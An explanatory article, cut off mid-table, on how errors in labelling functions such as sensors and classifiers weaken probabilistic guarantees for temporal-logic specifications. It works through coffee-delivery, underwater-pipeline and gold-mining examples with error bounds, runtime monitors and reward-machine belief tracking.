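# How errors in labelling functions affect probabilistic guarantees for temporal specifications

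## Temporal specifications and the labels they rely on

A temporal specification is a requirement about what a system does over time, such as "reach the depot after collecting gold" or "never leave the taxiway". Engineers write these requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language that software can check. When the system involves chance, they compute the probability that a run will meet the requirements. The requirements refer to conditions such as "gold collected" or "on the taxiway". In the mathematical model, a labelling function determines which conditions are true at each moment, and it is correct by definition. In a real robot or car, a sensor, a classifier or some other learned model does this, and it makes mistakes. A proof or probability based on mistaken labels may not hold for the real system.

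### One delivery as a formula

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) includes a widely used example in which a robot on a small grid has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations. Three atomic propositions, which are statements about the world that are either true or false at a given moment, are enough to describe the task: "coffee" (the robot is at the coffee machine), "office" and "decoration". The set of propositions that hold at one moment is that moment's label, and the sequence of labels over a run is a trace.

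*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a short run on the same grid. The robot starts one cell to the right of the coffee machine, steps left onto it, steps back, and goes down two cells to the office. Its trace has five labels, including one for the starting position: {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. Most are empty because most of the time nothing relevant to the task is happening.

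Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds specifications from such propositions with "not", "and", "or" and a few temporal operators. "Next coffee" is true at a step if coffee holds at the following step. "Eventually office" is true if office holds now or later, and "always not decoration" if no label from now on contains a decoration. "Until" joins two conditions, and De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define it exactly: "a until b" holds at step i if b holds at some step j, no earlier than i, and a holds at every step from i up to but not including j. The delivery task then becomes

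> eventually (coffee and eventually office), and always not decoration.

The nesting in the first half of the formula fixes the order, so a robot that visits the office and only then the coffee machine does not satisfy it.

Computer scientists first used LTL for concurrent programs, over infinite traces. Robot tasks usually end, so much of the work on them uses the finite-trace version that De Giacomo and Vardi study, in which some formulas change their meaning. On an infinite trace, "always eventually office" requires the robot to keep coming back to the office. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it requires only that the robot be in the office at the last step. Whether the whole run satisfies the formula then depends on the label at that step.

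### The labelling function and its stand-in

Toro Icarte and colleagues define the labelling function as one that takes a state, an action and the resulting state, and returns the set of propositions that are true of that transition. Each such set is a label, so with three propositions there are eight possible labels.

The labelling function takes the true state of the world as input, which a robot cannot observe. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) describes the usual arrangement in learned autonomy, in which a component such as a neural network maps a raw sensor reading, perhaps an image, to one of a finite set of symbols, and the controller sees only that symbol. In the definitions used in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the true labelling function determines the reward, but the agent can query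 only a model that takes its history of observations as input and may be wrong.

Any such stand-in is called a labeller. Each run has two traces: the true trace, the sequence of proposition sets that actually held, and the labelled trace, the sequence the labeller reported. A step where the two differ is a label error. The error is a false positive if the labeller reported a proposition that did not hold, and a false negative if it missed one that did.

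Parac and colleagues observe that most methods for learning task descriptions from experience assume a perfect labelling function. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) make a similar point in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* about controllers proved correct against a temporal logic formula. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that perception is accurate.

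### From formula to machine

Software usually evaluates a formula by turning it into an automaton instead of going back over the whole trace. An automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the current label. Every LTL formula on finite traces has a deterministic automaton (one whose rule always gives exactly one next state) that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) starts from this result.

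A reward machine is the same device, except that as it reads labels and moves between states, it also gives rewards according to the progress made. When the machine comes from an LTL formula, *Skill Machines* (2022) uses a reward of 1 for a transition into acceptance and 0 otherwise. Learning algorithms need the reward machine's state as extra memory because the robot's position alone does not determine its reward. For example, a robot arriving at the office receives 1 if it has been to the coffee machine and 0 if it has not. Position and reward machine state together determine the reward, so standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, works on the pair.

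The machine needs four states for the delivery: "no coffee yet", "has coffee", "done" and "failed". The table shows its state at each step of Parac and colleagues' run, once for the true trace and once for an invented labelled trace in which the labeller misses the coffee machine.

| Step | True label | Machine on the true trace | Reported label | Machine on the labelled trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
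| 0 | {} | no coffee yet | {} | no coffee yet |
| 1 | {coffee} | has coffee | {} | no coffee yet |
| 2 | {} | has coffee | {} | no coffee yet |
| 3 | {} | has coffee | {} | no coffee yet |
| 4 | {office} | done | {office} | no coffee yet |

Four of the five reported labels are right, and the machine is still in the wrong state from step 1 to the end. The rule looks only at the current state and the current label, so a correct label at step 4 cannot repair what went wrong at step 1. Li and colleagues warn of exactly this: when an agent updates its machine state recursively from predicted labels, one wrong prediction carries over into all the later ones. (Their remedy, and that of several others, is to keep a belief over machine states, meaning a probability for each.)

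The robot in the table has delivered the coffee but gets no credit. Exchanging the two traces gives the opposite error, in which the robot never goes near the coffee machine but the labeller reports coffee, so the state machine ends in "done" with no coffee delivered. This error is worse for a safety case because the record shows a success.

Some label errors are harmless. A false report of "office" doesn't change the machine's state if it is still in "no coffee yet", and neither does a second report of "coffee" once it has left that state. But a false report of "decoration" sends the machine permanently to "failed" from either state. The effect of an error depends on which label is wrong and on the machine's state at the time, so a labeller's per-step accuracy alone is a poor guide to how often the final verdict will be right.

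A more complex reward machine cannot always compensate for a poor labelling function. If a robot with coffee and a robot without it produce the same labelled trace but should receive different rewards, no machine that reads only those labels can assign both rewards correctly. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an example of this kind, in which a reward machine matches the rewards on the true labels but no reward machine matches them on the estimated labels.

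### Markov models and what a model checker computes

A trace describes one run, so calculating a probability requires a model of which runs can happen and how often. The simplest is a Markov chain, which has a set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next one that doesn't depend on earlier states. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent also picks an action in each state, and the action determines the distribution. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, use the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. In one cell, the action "east" moves the robot east with probability 0.6 and leaves it in place with probability 0.4. A rule for choosing actions is called a strategy or policy, and once it is fixed, only chance determines which run occurs.

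In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state. It receives an observation that several states may share, and has to act on the history of its observations and actions. When Kwiatkowska and colleagues make two cells of their grid look alike, no strategy that ignores the past has any chance of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. A strategy can succeed if it first goes east twice, to make the robot more likely to be in the right one of the two cells, and then turns south.

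A probabilistic model checker takes such a model and a formula and computes the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run meets the specification. For an MDP, it computes the highest or lowest probability that any strategy can achieve. A typical query is "What is the maximum probability of *not hazard until goal*?" Very small queries can be computed by hand. For example, a robot that keeps choosing "east" in the cell above leaves it within two steps with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. Value iteration, the method most of these tools use, repeats sums of this kind over all the states until the values converge or it reaches the time limit in the formula.

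A formula that involves memory, like the one for the delivery, is harder to check. The checker builds the automaton and then a product model, whose states pair a state of the world with a state of the automaton. For a task that ends, it computes the probability of reaching an accepting pair. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model but, for full LTL, doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For POMDPs with no limit on the number of steps, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case, so tools compute lower and upper bounds instead.

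The checker uses the labels when it builds the product. It reads each state's label from the model, where the label is correct by definition. (Model checkers usually label states and reward machines label transitions, but the difference doesn't matter here because a state can record the last transition.) A result such as 0.84 is exact for the model but doesn't account for errors a camera might make in labelling states.

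One can model the camera as part of the system. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, name autonomous systems with unreliable sensors as a use for POMDPs, and cite work that accounts for the uncertainty of deep-learning perception when verifying a whole system. The difficulty is obtaining the error probabilities. Probabilistic model checking began in the 1980s with randomised algorithms, in which the designer chooses the probabilities, but a classifier's error rate has to be measured. Badithela and colleagues note that perception models can perform very differently in scenes that look alike, for example when the angle of the sun changes.

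### Signals with a margin

Some requirements concern quantities, and a true-or-false label discards by how much they were met or missed. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps that information. Its basic statements compare a signal with a threshold, and it gives both a verdict and a score called robustness, in a form that goes back to *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010). *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists the basic rules. The score for "value at least threshold" is the value minus the threshold. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller score, and "or" takes the larger. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) treats the temporal operators as "and" and "or" applied over time, so "always" takes the minimum score over time and "eventually"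 takes the maximum.

Suppose the delivery robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from any decoration and must eventually come within 0.2 metres of the office desk. At four moments it measures distances of 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 metres to the nearest decoration. The margins are 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, so the "always" part scores 0.1, the smallest margin. The robot's closest approach to the desk is 0.15 metres, so the "eventually" part scores 0.05. The whole specification scores the smaller of the two, 0.05.

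*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that a positive score means the signal satisfies the formula and a negative score means it violates the formula. A score of zero is inconclusive. In *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), one example signal scores 0.1, and another, which enters a region the robot must avoid, scores −0.05.

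The size of the score helps in dealing with perception error, the numerical difference between an estimated quantity and its true value. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) proved, for a closely related logic, that if a signal satisfies a formula with robustness ε, then every signal that stays closer to it than ε also satisfies the formula. If the robot's distance estimates are never off by more than 0.04 metres, its score of 0.05 guarantees that the real run was acceptable. If they can be off by 0.1 metres, the run may still have been acceptable, but the score no longer guarantees it. The "coffee" label has no such margin, because it is either right or wrong and the formula does not measure how close a wrong label was to being right.

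### Three statements about one run

Suppose the delivery robot's log reads {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. Anyone can run the automaton on this labelled trace and confirm that it satisfies the formula. But the person waiting for the coffee wants to know whether the true trace, meaning the labels that actually held at each step, satisfies it. Unless the labeller is perfect, the log cannot establish this, and the most one can usually claim is that the true trace satisfies the formula with probability at least p, given certain assumptions about the labeller.

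The crudest way to take the step needs one line. If the labelled trace satisfies the formula and contains no errors, the true trace satisfies it as well. Hence

> P(true trace satisfies) ≥ P(labelled trace satisfies) − P(the two traces differ).

If 95% of labelled traces satisfy the formula and at most 3% of runs contain a label error, then at least 92% of true traces satisfy it. The bound is pessimistic because it counts harmless errors too. It also needs an error rate per run, which can be far higher than the rate per step when runs are long. The 3% limit must hold for the runs the robot will actually make, and logic alone cannot establish this because it depends on the labeller and its surroundings.

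The 92% is a forecast made before the run. The probability that an accepted log records a real delivery is a different quantity, which depends on how often deliveries succeed. If a robot completes the task in only 10 of 1,000 runs, and the labeller accepts every real success but also wrongly accepts about 1% of the failures, there will be ten true acceptances and about ten false ones. An accepted log then has only about a 50% chance of recording a real delivery, even though the labeller gets 99% of runs right. Badithela and colleagues compute the satisfaction probability for a given true state of the environment, using a confusion matrix (a table of how often a classifier reports each class for each true class). They note that a figure for the system overall likewise requires the probability distribution over those true states.

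## An underwater vehicle: how detector errors add up through a formula

The satisfaction probabilities of the true and labelled traces differ by no more than the chance that a run contains a label error, and an error rate per step puts a limit on that chance. Suppose a run has T steps and the probability of a label error at each step is at most e. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of an error somewhere in the run is at most T times e. So for any specification,

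> |P(true trace satisfies) − P(labelled trace satisfies)| ≤ P(at least one label error) ≤ T × e.

Suppose T = 100 and the labelled trace satisfies the specification with probability 0.99. If e = 0.001, then Te = 0.1 and the true trace satisfies the specification with probability at least 0.89. If e = 0.01, then Te = 1 and the lower bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing even though the labeller is right 99% of the time.

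The bound is weak because it assumes nothing about how errors at different steps relate to each other. In the worst case, the labeller makes exactly one error in every run, at a random step, which gives an error rate of 0.01 per step. If errors are independent and occur at the same rate, 37% of runs have none (0.99 to the power 100), and the guarantee becomes 0.36. If the labeller is wrong at every step in 1% of runs and makes no errors in the rest, the rate per step is still 0.01, but 99% of runs have no errors and the guarantee is 0.98.

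The value of e has to come from somewhere. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed taking it partly from learning theory, which can put an upper limit on a classifier's true error rate using its performance on training data. Safety engineers could then carry that limit into the probability of a hazard. But the bounds available for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured error, and multiplying by T makes that looseness worse. (Estimating e from labelled examples takes a great many of them when e has to be small.)

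### Which errors can do harm

Often only one of the two kinds of labelling error can make a trace that violates the formula appear to satisfy it. If the labelled trace satisfies "always not hazard" but the true trace does not, the labeller must have missed a hazard at some step. False alarms cannot cause this, so e only needs to be the probability that a step contains a hazard that the labeller misses. If hazards are present at 2% of steps and the labeller misses 5% of them, that probability is 0.001, however many false alarms there are. False alarms still weaken the guarantee, because each one makes the labelled trace fail and so lowers the satisfaction probability from which the error term is subtracted.

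For "eventually goal", by contrast, only a false report of the goal can make a failed run look like a success. If false positives occur independently with probability 0.01 per step, a robot that never gets near its goal still has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of passing a 100-step run.

The same reasoning applies to longer formulas if we first rewrite them so that "not" appears only directly in front of propositions. A wrong pass then requires a false positive for a proposition without a "not" or a false negative for a proposition with one. In the coffee delivery example, the errors that can cause a wrong pass are false positives for "coffee" and "office" and false negatives for "decoration".

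These refinements do not help over an unlimited horizon if the error rate stays constant. The product T × e exceeds 1 once T exceeds 1/e, and with independent errors the chance of an error-free run falls towards zero. At a false-goal rate of only 0.001, a robot that never reaches its goal has a 50% chance of a spurious success after 693 steps and a 99% chance after about 4,600. For "always not hazard", a false alarm eventually makes every labelled trace violate the specification, so the labelled probability is zero and subtracting the error term from it gives no useful lower bound. The bound can work on an endless run only if the error rates shrink fast enough that their sum over all steps stays below 1, which does not happen with a sensor of fixed quality. Otherwise, engineers have to state the guarantee for a fixed number of steps.

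### Losing the pipeline

The T × e bound ignores most of the structure of the formula. *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors* (Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2020) works out how errors pass through each operator. Its example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and scans it for defects with two side-looking sonars. If the vehicle loses sight of the pipeline, it has to find it again within d seconds, where d is between 5 and 30. If it fails, a monitor (a program that checks a specification while the system runs) should raise an alarm, after which the vehicle surfaces and a ship's crew collects it. A false alarm wastes the ship's trip, while a missed alarm is a safety problem because the lost vehicle may drift into an area where surfacing risks a collision, such as near a busy port.

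The pipeline detector gives one of three answers at each moment: "true" (the pipeline is in view), "false" (it is not) or "unknown". "Unknown" is included because some perception systems use statistical tests, which do not always have enough data to reach a conclusion. The pipeline is either in view or not, so there are six combinations of answer and truth, and Ruchkin and colleagues model a detector as a probability distribution over them. The false-positive rate is the probability of "true" when no pipeline is in view. The false-negative rate is the probability of any answer other than "true" when one is in view, so "unknown" counts as a miss.

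A formula that combines detectors has to be evaluated twice, once on the truths with ordinary logic and once on the detectors' answers with a three-valued logic. In the three-valued logic, "and" gives "true" if both parts are true, "false" if either part is false, and "unknown" otherwise. "Or" follows the same rule with "true" and "false" swapped. As in STL, "eventually" becomes a long "or" over successive readings and "always" a long "and", so any formula with time limits is itself a detector, with its own answer, truth and error rates. "Not" comes in three versions, which differ only in whether "unknown" stays unknown, becomes true or becomes false, so the designer can decide how cautious the monitor should be.

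The monitor for a lost pipeline comes down to an "and" over d + 1 readings. It raises an alarm if the first reading is anything but "true" and each of the next d readings is a definite "false". Suppose the pipeline really is out of view for the whole time. One false sighting is enough to suppress the alarm, and so is one "unknown" after the first reading. Write f for the detector's false-positive rate and u for the probability of "unknown" when there is no pipeline. Then

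> probability of missing a real loss = 1 − (1 − f) × (1 − f − u)^d.

With f = 0.1, u = 0 and d = 10, this is 1 − 0.9^11, or 0.686. (The paper's discussion gives 0.651, the value for ten readings instead of eleven.) The T × e bound would be 1.1 here, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. If the detector returned "unknown" 5% of the time, the miss rate would rise to 0.82. The underlying problem is again the spurious goal, since finding the pipeline is an "eventually" requirement and a false sighting satisfies it.

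Ruchkin and colleagues also studied a monitor for reliable following, which requires the pipeline to be in view at every reading. The monitor raises an alarm at a single "false", so it is prone to false alarms. *Supplementary Materials for Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties over Stochastic Detectors* (2020) derives the false-alarm rate, which is again 0.686 when the detector misses the pipeline 10% of the time and d is 10. The opposite mistakes, false alarms about a lost pipeline and missed lapses in following, barely exceeded a rate of 0.01, since they usually require the detector to be wrong many times in a row. Their rates are also harder to calculate, because "the pipeline came back at some point" covers everything from a one-second glimpse to a full recovery, and the result depends on how common each case is.

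Multiplying the probabilities together assumes that, given the truth at every moment, the detector's answers at different moments are independent, and that each answer depends only on the truth at its own moment. Both assumptions can hold even if the pipeline stays in view for minutes at a time. Ruchkin and colleagues also assume that the error rates do not change over time. Their software takes the independence assumptions as an input and rewrites the expression for the monitor's error rate, step by step, until it contains only quantities that the user knows or can measure. The user has to choose the rewriting rules, and with a bad choice the program may never finish.

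### Seventy-three simulated missions

For the evaluation, Ruchkin and colleagues ran 73 simulated missions totalling 7.7 hours, with one pipeline reading per second. They built in false-positive and false-negative rates of 0.1 so that they could calculate the monitors' true error rates and compare estimates against them. They set the probability of "unknown" to zero for simplicity, so the experiment tested only the two-valued part of the model.

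One estimate came from the formula, with f measured on the detector's data, and the other from running the monitor and counting its mistakes. On the full data, both estimated the miss rate for a lost pipeline about equally well, with a root-mean-square error over values of d from 2 to 30 of 0.015 for the formula and 0.013 for counting. The formula did better when data were scarce because it uses every second without a pipeline, while counting uses only complete losses. At d = 10, seconds without a pipeline were 1.58 times as common as complete losses, which become rarer as d grows. An engineer who changes d can also reuse the measured rates in the formula, but would have to repeat the counting.

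The most useful finding was the miss rate. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, the monitor would overlook most real losses, and Ruchkin and colleagues write that they had not expected this. A better detector would lower the miss rate, which the formula puts at 0.105 for f = 0.01. So would a looser definition of a loss, such as the pipeline being out of view for two seconds out of three. If the monitor raised an alarm whenever at least eight of the eleven readings were "false", it would miss a loss only when there were four or more false sightings. By a rough calculation, that happens less than 2% of the time at f = 0.1. However, the monitor would also raise some alarms when the pipeline had really been in view for up to three of the eleven seconds.

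Ruchkin and colleagues then tested a case where their independence assumption fails. They made the detector's error rate depend on its last five answers, so that errors tended to persist and the rate could rise from 0.1 to 0.5. At the strongest settings, the miss rate calculated with the formula was more than 0.1 higher than the counted one. They argue that for both monitors the independence assumption is conservative, giving an upper bound on the true error rate.

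That seems right for the two rates they computed. A single false sighting in eleven readings causes a miss, and errors that bunch together leave more stretches of eleven without any. But the opposite holds for a mistake that takes many wrong readings in a row. Suppose the pipeline is in view for all eleven seconds and the detector misses it 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of eleven straight misses, and so of a false alarm about a lost pipeline, is one in a hundred billion. If a sonar that misses once keeps missing for the whole period, the chance is one in ten. Anyone who assumes independence therefore needs to check, for each formula and each direction of error, whether the assumption makes the result too high or too low.

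A change to the detector or the sampling rate would require measuring the error rates again, but Ruchkin and colleagues expect the rates to remain valid if the vehicle gets a better controller. The rates are conditional on whether the pipeline is in view, and a better controller changes how often it is. This reasoning holds only if the new controller doesn't also change the sonar images, for instance by steering the vehicle over the pipeline at a different height.

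### Stuttered, lost, reordered and corrupted observations

When nobody has a credible error rate, one can still ask which verdicts hold regardless of where the errors occur. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a monitor that reads a run as it happens. It returns "true" once its observations guarantee the specification, "false" once they rule it out, and "undecided" until then. These observations may cover only some of the propositions, but they are assumed to be correct. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, drop the assumption of correctness. One of their examples is the Mars Science Laboratory rover, whose data arrive out of order, with some low-priority messages days late.

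*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) expresses this work in a single logic with four basic kinds of damage to a trace. Stuttering repeats an observation, loss drops one, reordering swaps two adjacent ones, and corruption, which includes label errors, replaces an observation with any other.

A formula is immune to a kind of damage if the monitor always reaches the same verdict on the damaged trace as on the original. Trustworthiness is a weaker property that applies to individual verdicts. A verdict such as "true" is trustworthy if, whenever the monitor reaches it on the damaged trace, it would also have reached it on the original. Ferguson and colleagues prove that a formula immune to one instance of damage is immune to any number of instances, because the verdict stays the same after each one.

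Applied to parts of the coffee delivery, on runs with no fixed end, these definitions give the following results.

| Formula | Stuttering | Loss | Reordering | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eventually coffee | immune | "true" is trustworthy | immune | no protection |
| always not decoration | immune | "false" is trustworthy | immune | no protection |
| eventually (coffee and eventually office) | immune | "true" is trustworthy | no protection | no protection |
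| next coffee | no protection | no protection | no protection | no protection |

If a log with gaps contains "coffee", the complete log contains it too, so a verdict of "true" is reliable for the first formula. A verdict of "undecided" may be wrong, because the missing entry may have been the visit to the coffee machine. Reordering makes verdicts on the third formula unreliable, because a robot that visited the office first can appear to have visited it second.

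A verdict is also trivially trustworthy if the monitor can never reach it. No finite record can establish "always p", so no damage to the record can produce a wrong "true" for it. Ferguson and colleagues use this case to correct a theorem in the 2021 article, where Kauffman and colleagues stated that "true" is trustworthy under loss exactly when inserting extra observations can never make a satisfied formula fail. That condition is sufficient but not necessary, because "always p" has a trustworthy "true" even though a single inserted observation can violate it.

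The last column of the table would be the same for any useful formula. Ferguson and colleagues prove that a formula is immune to corruption only if its verdict is the same for every finite trace. Immunity to one corruption implies immunity to any number, and enough corruptions can turn any trace into any other of the same length, so the verdict cannot depend on which events occurred. The only immune formulas are therefore those that are true whatever happens, those that are false whatever happens, and those that no finite trace can settle, such as "always eventually office" on an endless run. Kauffman and colleagues conclude that many of the most common properties can survive an unreliable channel, but this conclusion helps little when a labeller reports wrong labels.

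Corruption in this sense allows more kinds of error than many real labellers make, though, because any label can turn into any other. If a labeller sometimes misses the coffee machine but never reports one that isn't there, a verdict of "true" for "eventually coffee" can still be trusted.

A second source of data can also help. Suppose one link may swap two neighbouring readings, another may corrupt a single reading, and both deliver the same sequence of three different values. Ferguson and colleagues show that the first two values must be correct. A swap among the three would put two values in the wrong place, and a single corruption on the second link could reproduce only one of those errors. The third value remains uncertain because the first link may have swapped it with a fourth.

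Limiting the number of corruptions can also recover a guarantee. If at most l observations are corrupt, then k + l reports of a proposition guarantee at least k real occurrences, since at most l of the reports are false. Ferguson and colleagues also prove that any LTL condition on the received trace that guarantees k real occurrences implies k + l reports, so no weaker test is sufficient. For example, if at most one observation is corrupt, a single "coffee" in the log could be false, but two mean that the robot was at the machine at least once.

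An error rate can be used to set the limit on the number of errors. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 0.01 per step, more than four occur in only 0.3% of 100-step runs. If the monitor for "eventually goal" waits for five reports instead of one, the chance of passing a robot that never reached its goal drops from as much as 63% to at most 0.3%. The robot then has to stay at the goal long enough for the labeller to report it five times. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but a labeller that looks repeatedly at the same scene often repeats the same mistake.

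## A mining robot: tracking progress on a task when events are uncertain

Repeated mistakes matter more when an agent acts on its labels, because it can keep returning to the place where the labeller is wrong. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a mining robot that must dig up at least one piece of gold and take it to a depot. The robot knows its position on a small grid but cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks like gold. It therefore never knows for certain whether it has dug up any gold, which is the first half of its task.

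The reward machine resembles the one for coffee delivery. Its states are "no gold yet", "has gold" and "done", and it gives a reward of 1 when the robot brings gold to the depot. Four cells on the right of the grid contain gold, and two cells in the second column contain pyrite. The robot has an estimate, for each of these six cells, of the probability that digging there yields gold. The estimates are imperfect, and those for the two pyrite cells are 0.6 and 0.3.

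### A labelling function the agent cannot query

Li and colleagues call the general setting a noisy reward machine environment. It consists of a partially observable world, a reward machine, a true labelling function that is hidden from the agent, and an "abstraction model" that the agent can query. From the history of observations and actions, the abstraction model may estimate a set of propositions, a probability for each possible set, or a probability for each state of the reward machine. The model can be a sensor, a purpose-built classifier or a general vision-language model. In one test, GPT-4o did nearly as well as a custom-trained model.

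The agent receives the true rewards during training, and computing them requires the true labels. After training, the agent runs without either. This is realistic for a robot that learns in a simulator, where the true labels are available, and then works somewhere they are not.

### What a better model can change

The agent's problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state is a pair: the state of the world, s, and the state of the reward machine, u. When the agent takes action a, the world moves to s′ with its usual probability and the machine follows the true label:

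> P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Here L is the true labelling function and δ is the rule that determines the machine's next state. Li and colleagues prove that any policy for the noisy setting has a counterpart in this POMDP that behaves the same way after every history and has the same expected return.

The abstraction model does not appear in the POMDP. It computes its output from the history, which the agent already has, so the output contains no new information. It follows, as a second theorem, that replacing one abstraction model with another never changes the optimal behaviour, though a good model can make that behaviour much easier to learn. The theorem doesn't cover adding a sensor, because a new sensor changes the observations and therefore the POMDP.

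According to a third theorem, seeing the true label after each action makes no difference to the optimal behaviour of an agent that can observe the full state of the world, because the labels are a function of what it has already seen. This applies to Gold Mining, where the same cells contain gold in every episode and the robot always knows where it is. The best policy is therefore to dig at a gold cell and then go to the depot. A robot could in principle learn this from the rewards alone, however poor its guesses about the cells.

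When part of the state is hidden, access to the true labels can greatly increase an agent's reward. Li and colleagues give the example of a world that is in one of two states with equal probability and stays there, while the agent sees the same observation at every step. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first state, and the other gives a reward of 1 in the second. Without labels, the agent can only guess, so its average reward is 0.5 per step. If a label reveals the state after the first action, the agent can get a reward of 1 at every later step.

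### Three ways of tracking the machine

Li and colleagues split the agent into two parts. One estimates a belief over the machine's states, and the other uses this belief and the history to choose actions. The correct belief is the probability of each machine state given everything the agent has observed and done. Li and colleagues compare three ways of estimating this belief.

The simplest, called Naive, feeds the abstraction model's best guess into the machine as if it were the true label. The coffee example did the same, and one missed label left the machine in the wrong state for good. In the mining example, Naive counts a cell as gold if its probability of being gold is at least 0.5. This is correct for every cell except the pyrite cell whose probability is 0.6. If the robot digs there, Naive records "has gold" with complete certainty.

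Independent belief updating (IBU) keeps the probabilities. Write b_t(u) for the belief that the machine is in state u at step t, and M_t(σ) for the probability that the abstraction model gives to the label σ at that step. Then

> b_t(u) = sum of b_{t−1}(u′) × M_t(σ), over all pairs (u′, σ) for which δ(u′, σ) = u.

Each term covers one way of reaching u, in which the machine was in u′ and the label σ moved it to u. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the new label is independent of everything the old belief was based on.

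Suppose the robot digs repeatedly at the cell with a 0.3 chance of gold. Let b_k be its belief in "has gold" after k digs. The machine is in that state either because it was there already or because the latest dig moved it there, so

> b_k = b_{k−1} + 0.3 × (1 − b_{k−1}), which gives b_k = 1 − 0.7^k.

| Digs at the same cell | IBU belief in "has gold" | Correct belief, given a 0.3 chance of gold |
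|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The cell either contains gold or doesn't, so every dig there has the same result and the robot learns nothing by digging again. But IBU treats each dig as an independent chance of getting gold, so nine digs at this cell would satisfy an instruction to deliver once the robot was 95% sure of having gold. The cell actually contains pyrite, so even a probability of 0.3 is too high. Assuming independent errors makes the robot overconfident here, whereas it made the estimate too pessimistic for the underwater vehicle's missed alarms.

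Parac and colleagues observed a similar build-up using the same kind of update in the office world. When the sensors for both coffee and office are noisy, each step adds a small probability that the machine has reached its accepting state by mistake. Over a long episode, the total can become large enough to end the episode early.

An easy fix for the mining robot is to update its belief only the first time it digs at each cell. Earlier work on small, discrete worlds does this, but the approach becomes impractical when the observations are images, because the agent would need to know which of a practically unlimited number of views share the same error.

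The third method, temporal dependency modelling (TDM), uses an abstraction model that predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history instead of combining labels by a fixed rule. One way to build such a model is to train a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, on histories paired with the true machine states. If, in the training data, a second dig at the same cell never succeeds after the first one fails, the network can learn that repeating a dig is pointless.

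### Consistency

Li and colleagues compare methods that need different abstraction models by how well each would do with its best possible model. They call a method consistent if there is an abstraction model that lets it produce the correct belief after every possible history.

All three methods are consistent when the agent observes the full state, because an ideal model could then report every label, or the machine's state, with certainty. When part of the state is hidden, only TDM is consistent. In the two-state world, for example, suppose a proposition is true in the first state and false in the second, and the machine moves permanently from "start" to "seen" once the proposition has held. If the observations reveal nothing, the correct belief in "seen" stays at 0.5. Naive can't represent this because it always picks a single machine state.

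IBU can represent a belief of 0.5, but it fails if evidence arrives late. Suppose the first observation is uninformative and the next one reveals that the world is in the second state. The proposition was therefore never true, and the correct belief in "seen" drops from 0.5 to zero. But IBU only moves probability forward through the machine and cannot use later evidence to correct an earlier judgement. Because the machine has no transition out of "seen", IBU's belief in it can never fall.

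Consistency is a weak property, though. TDM has it almost by definition, since its ideal model is one that outputs the correct belief. IBU is consistent in Gold Mining, where the robot observes the full state, but it still makes serious errors there because its model is not ideal. Training can't fix a method's lack of consistency, but even a consistent method may perform badly with every model that someone can actually build.

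### Four test environments

Besides Gold Mining, Li and colleagues used two grid worlds with image observations and a simulated robot car. In each of the three, they collected 2,000 training episodes with a random policy and labelled them with the true propositions and machine states. This produced 103,000 interactions in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. They trained the abstraction models for all three methods on equivalent data, and confirmed on 100 separate episodes that important propositions, such as running a red light, remained uncertain.

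The experiments compared the methods with an Oracle agent, which can query the true labelling function, and with a memory-only agent, which learns from its history without using the reward machine. In the three larger environments, the learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for training neural-network policies, and the results are averages over eight runs.

TDM learned at about the same speed as the Oracle and reached similar final performance in all four environments. The memory-only agent made little progress in any of them, even though, according to the theorems, the history contains all the information it needs. The other two methods succeeded in some environments and failed in others.

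| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | digs at the pyrite cell with probability 0.6, then goes to the depot | digs repeatedly at the same cells | digs at several different cells |
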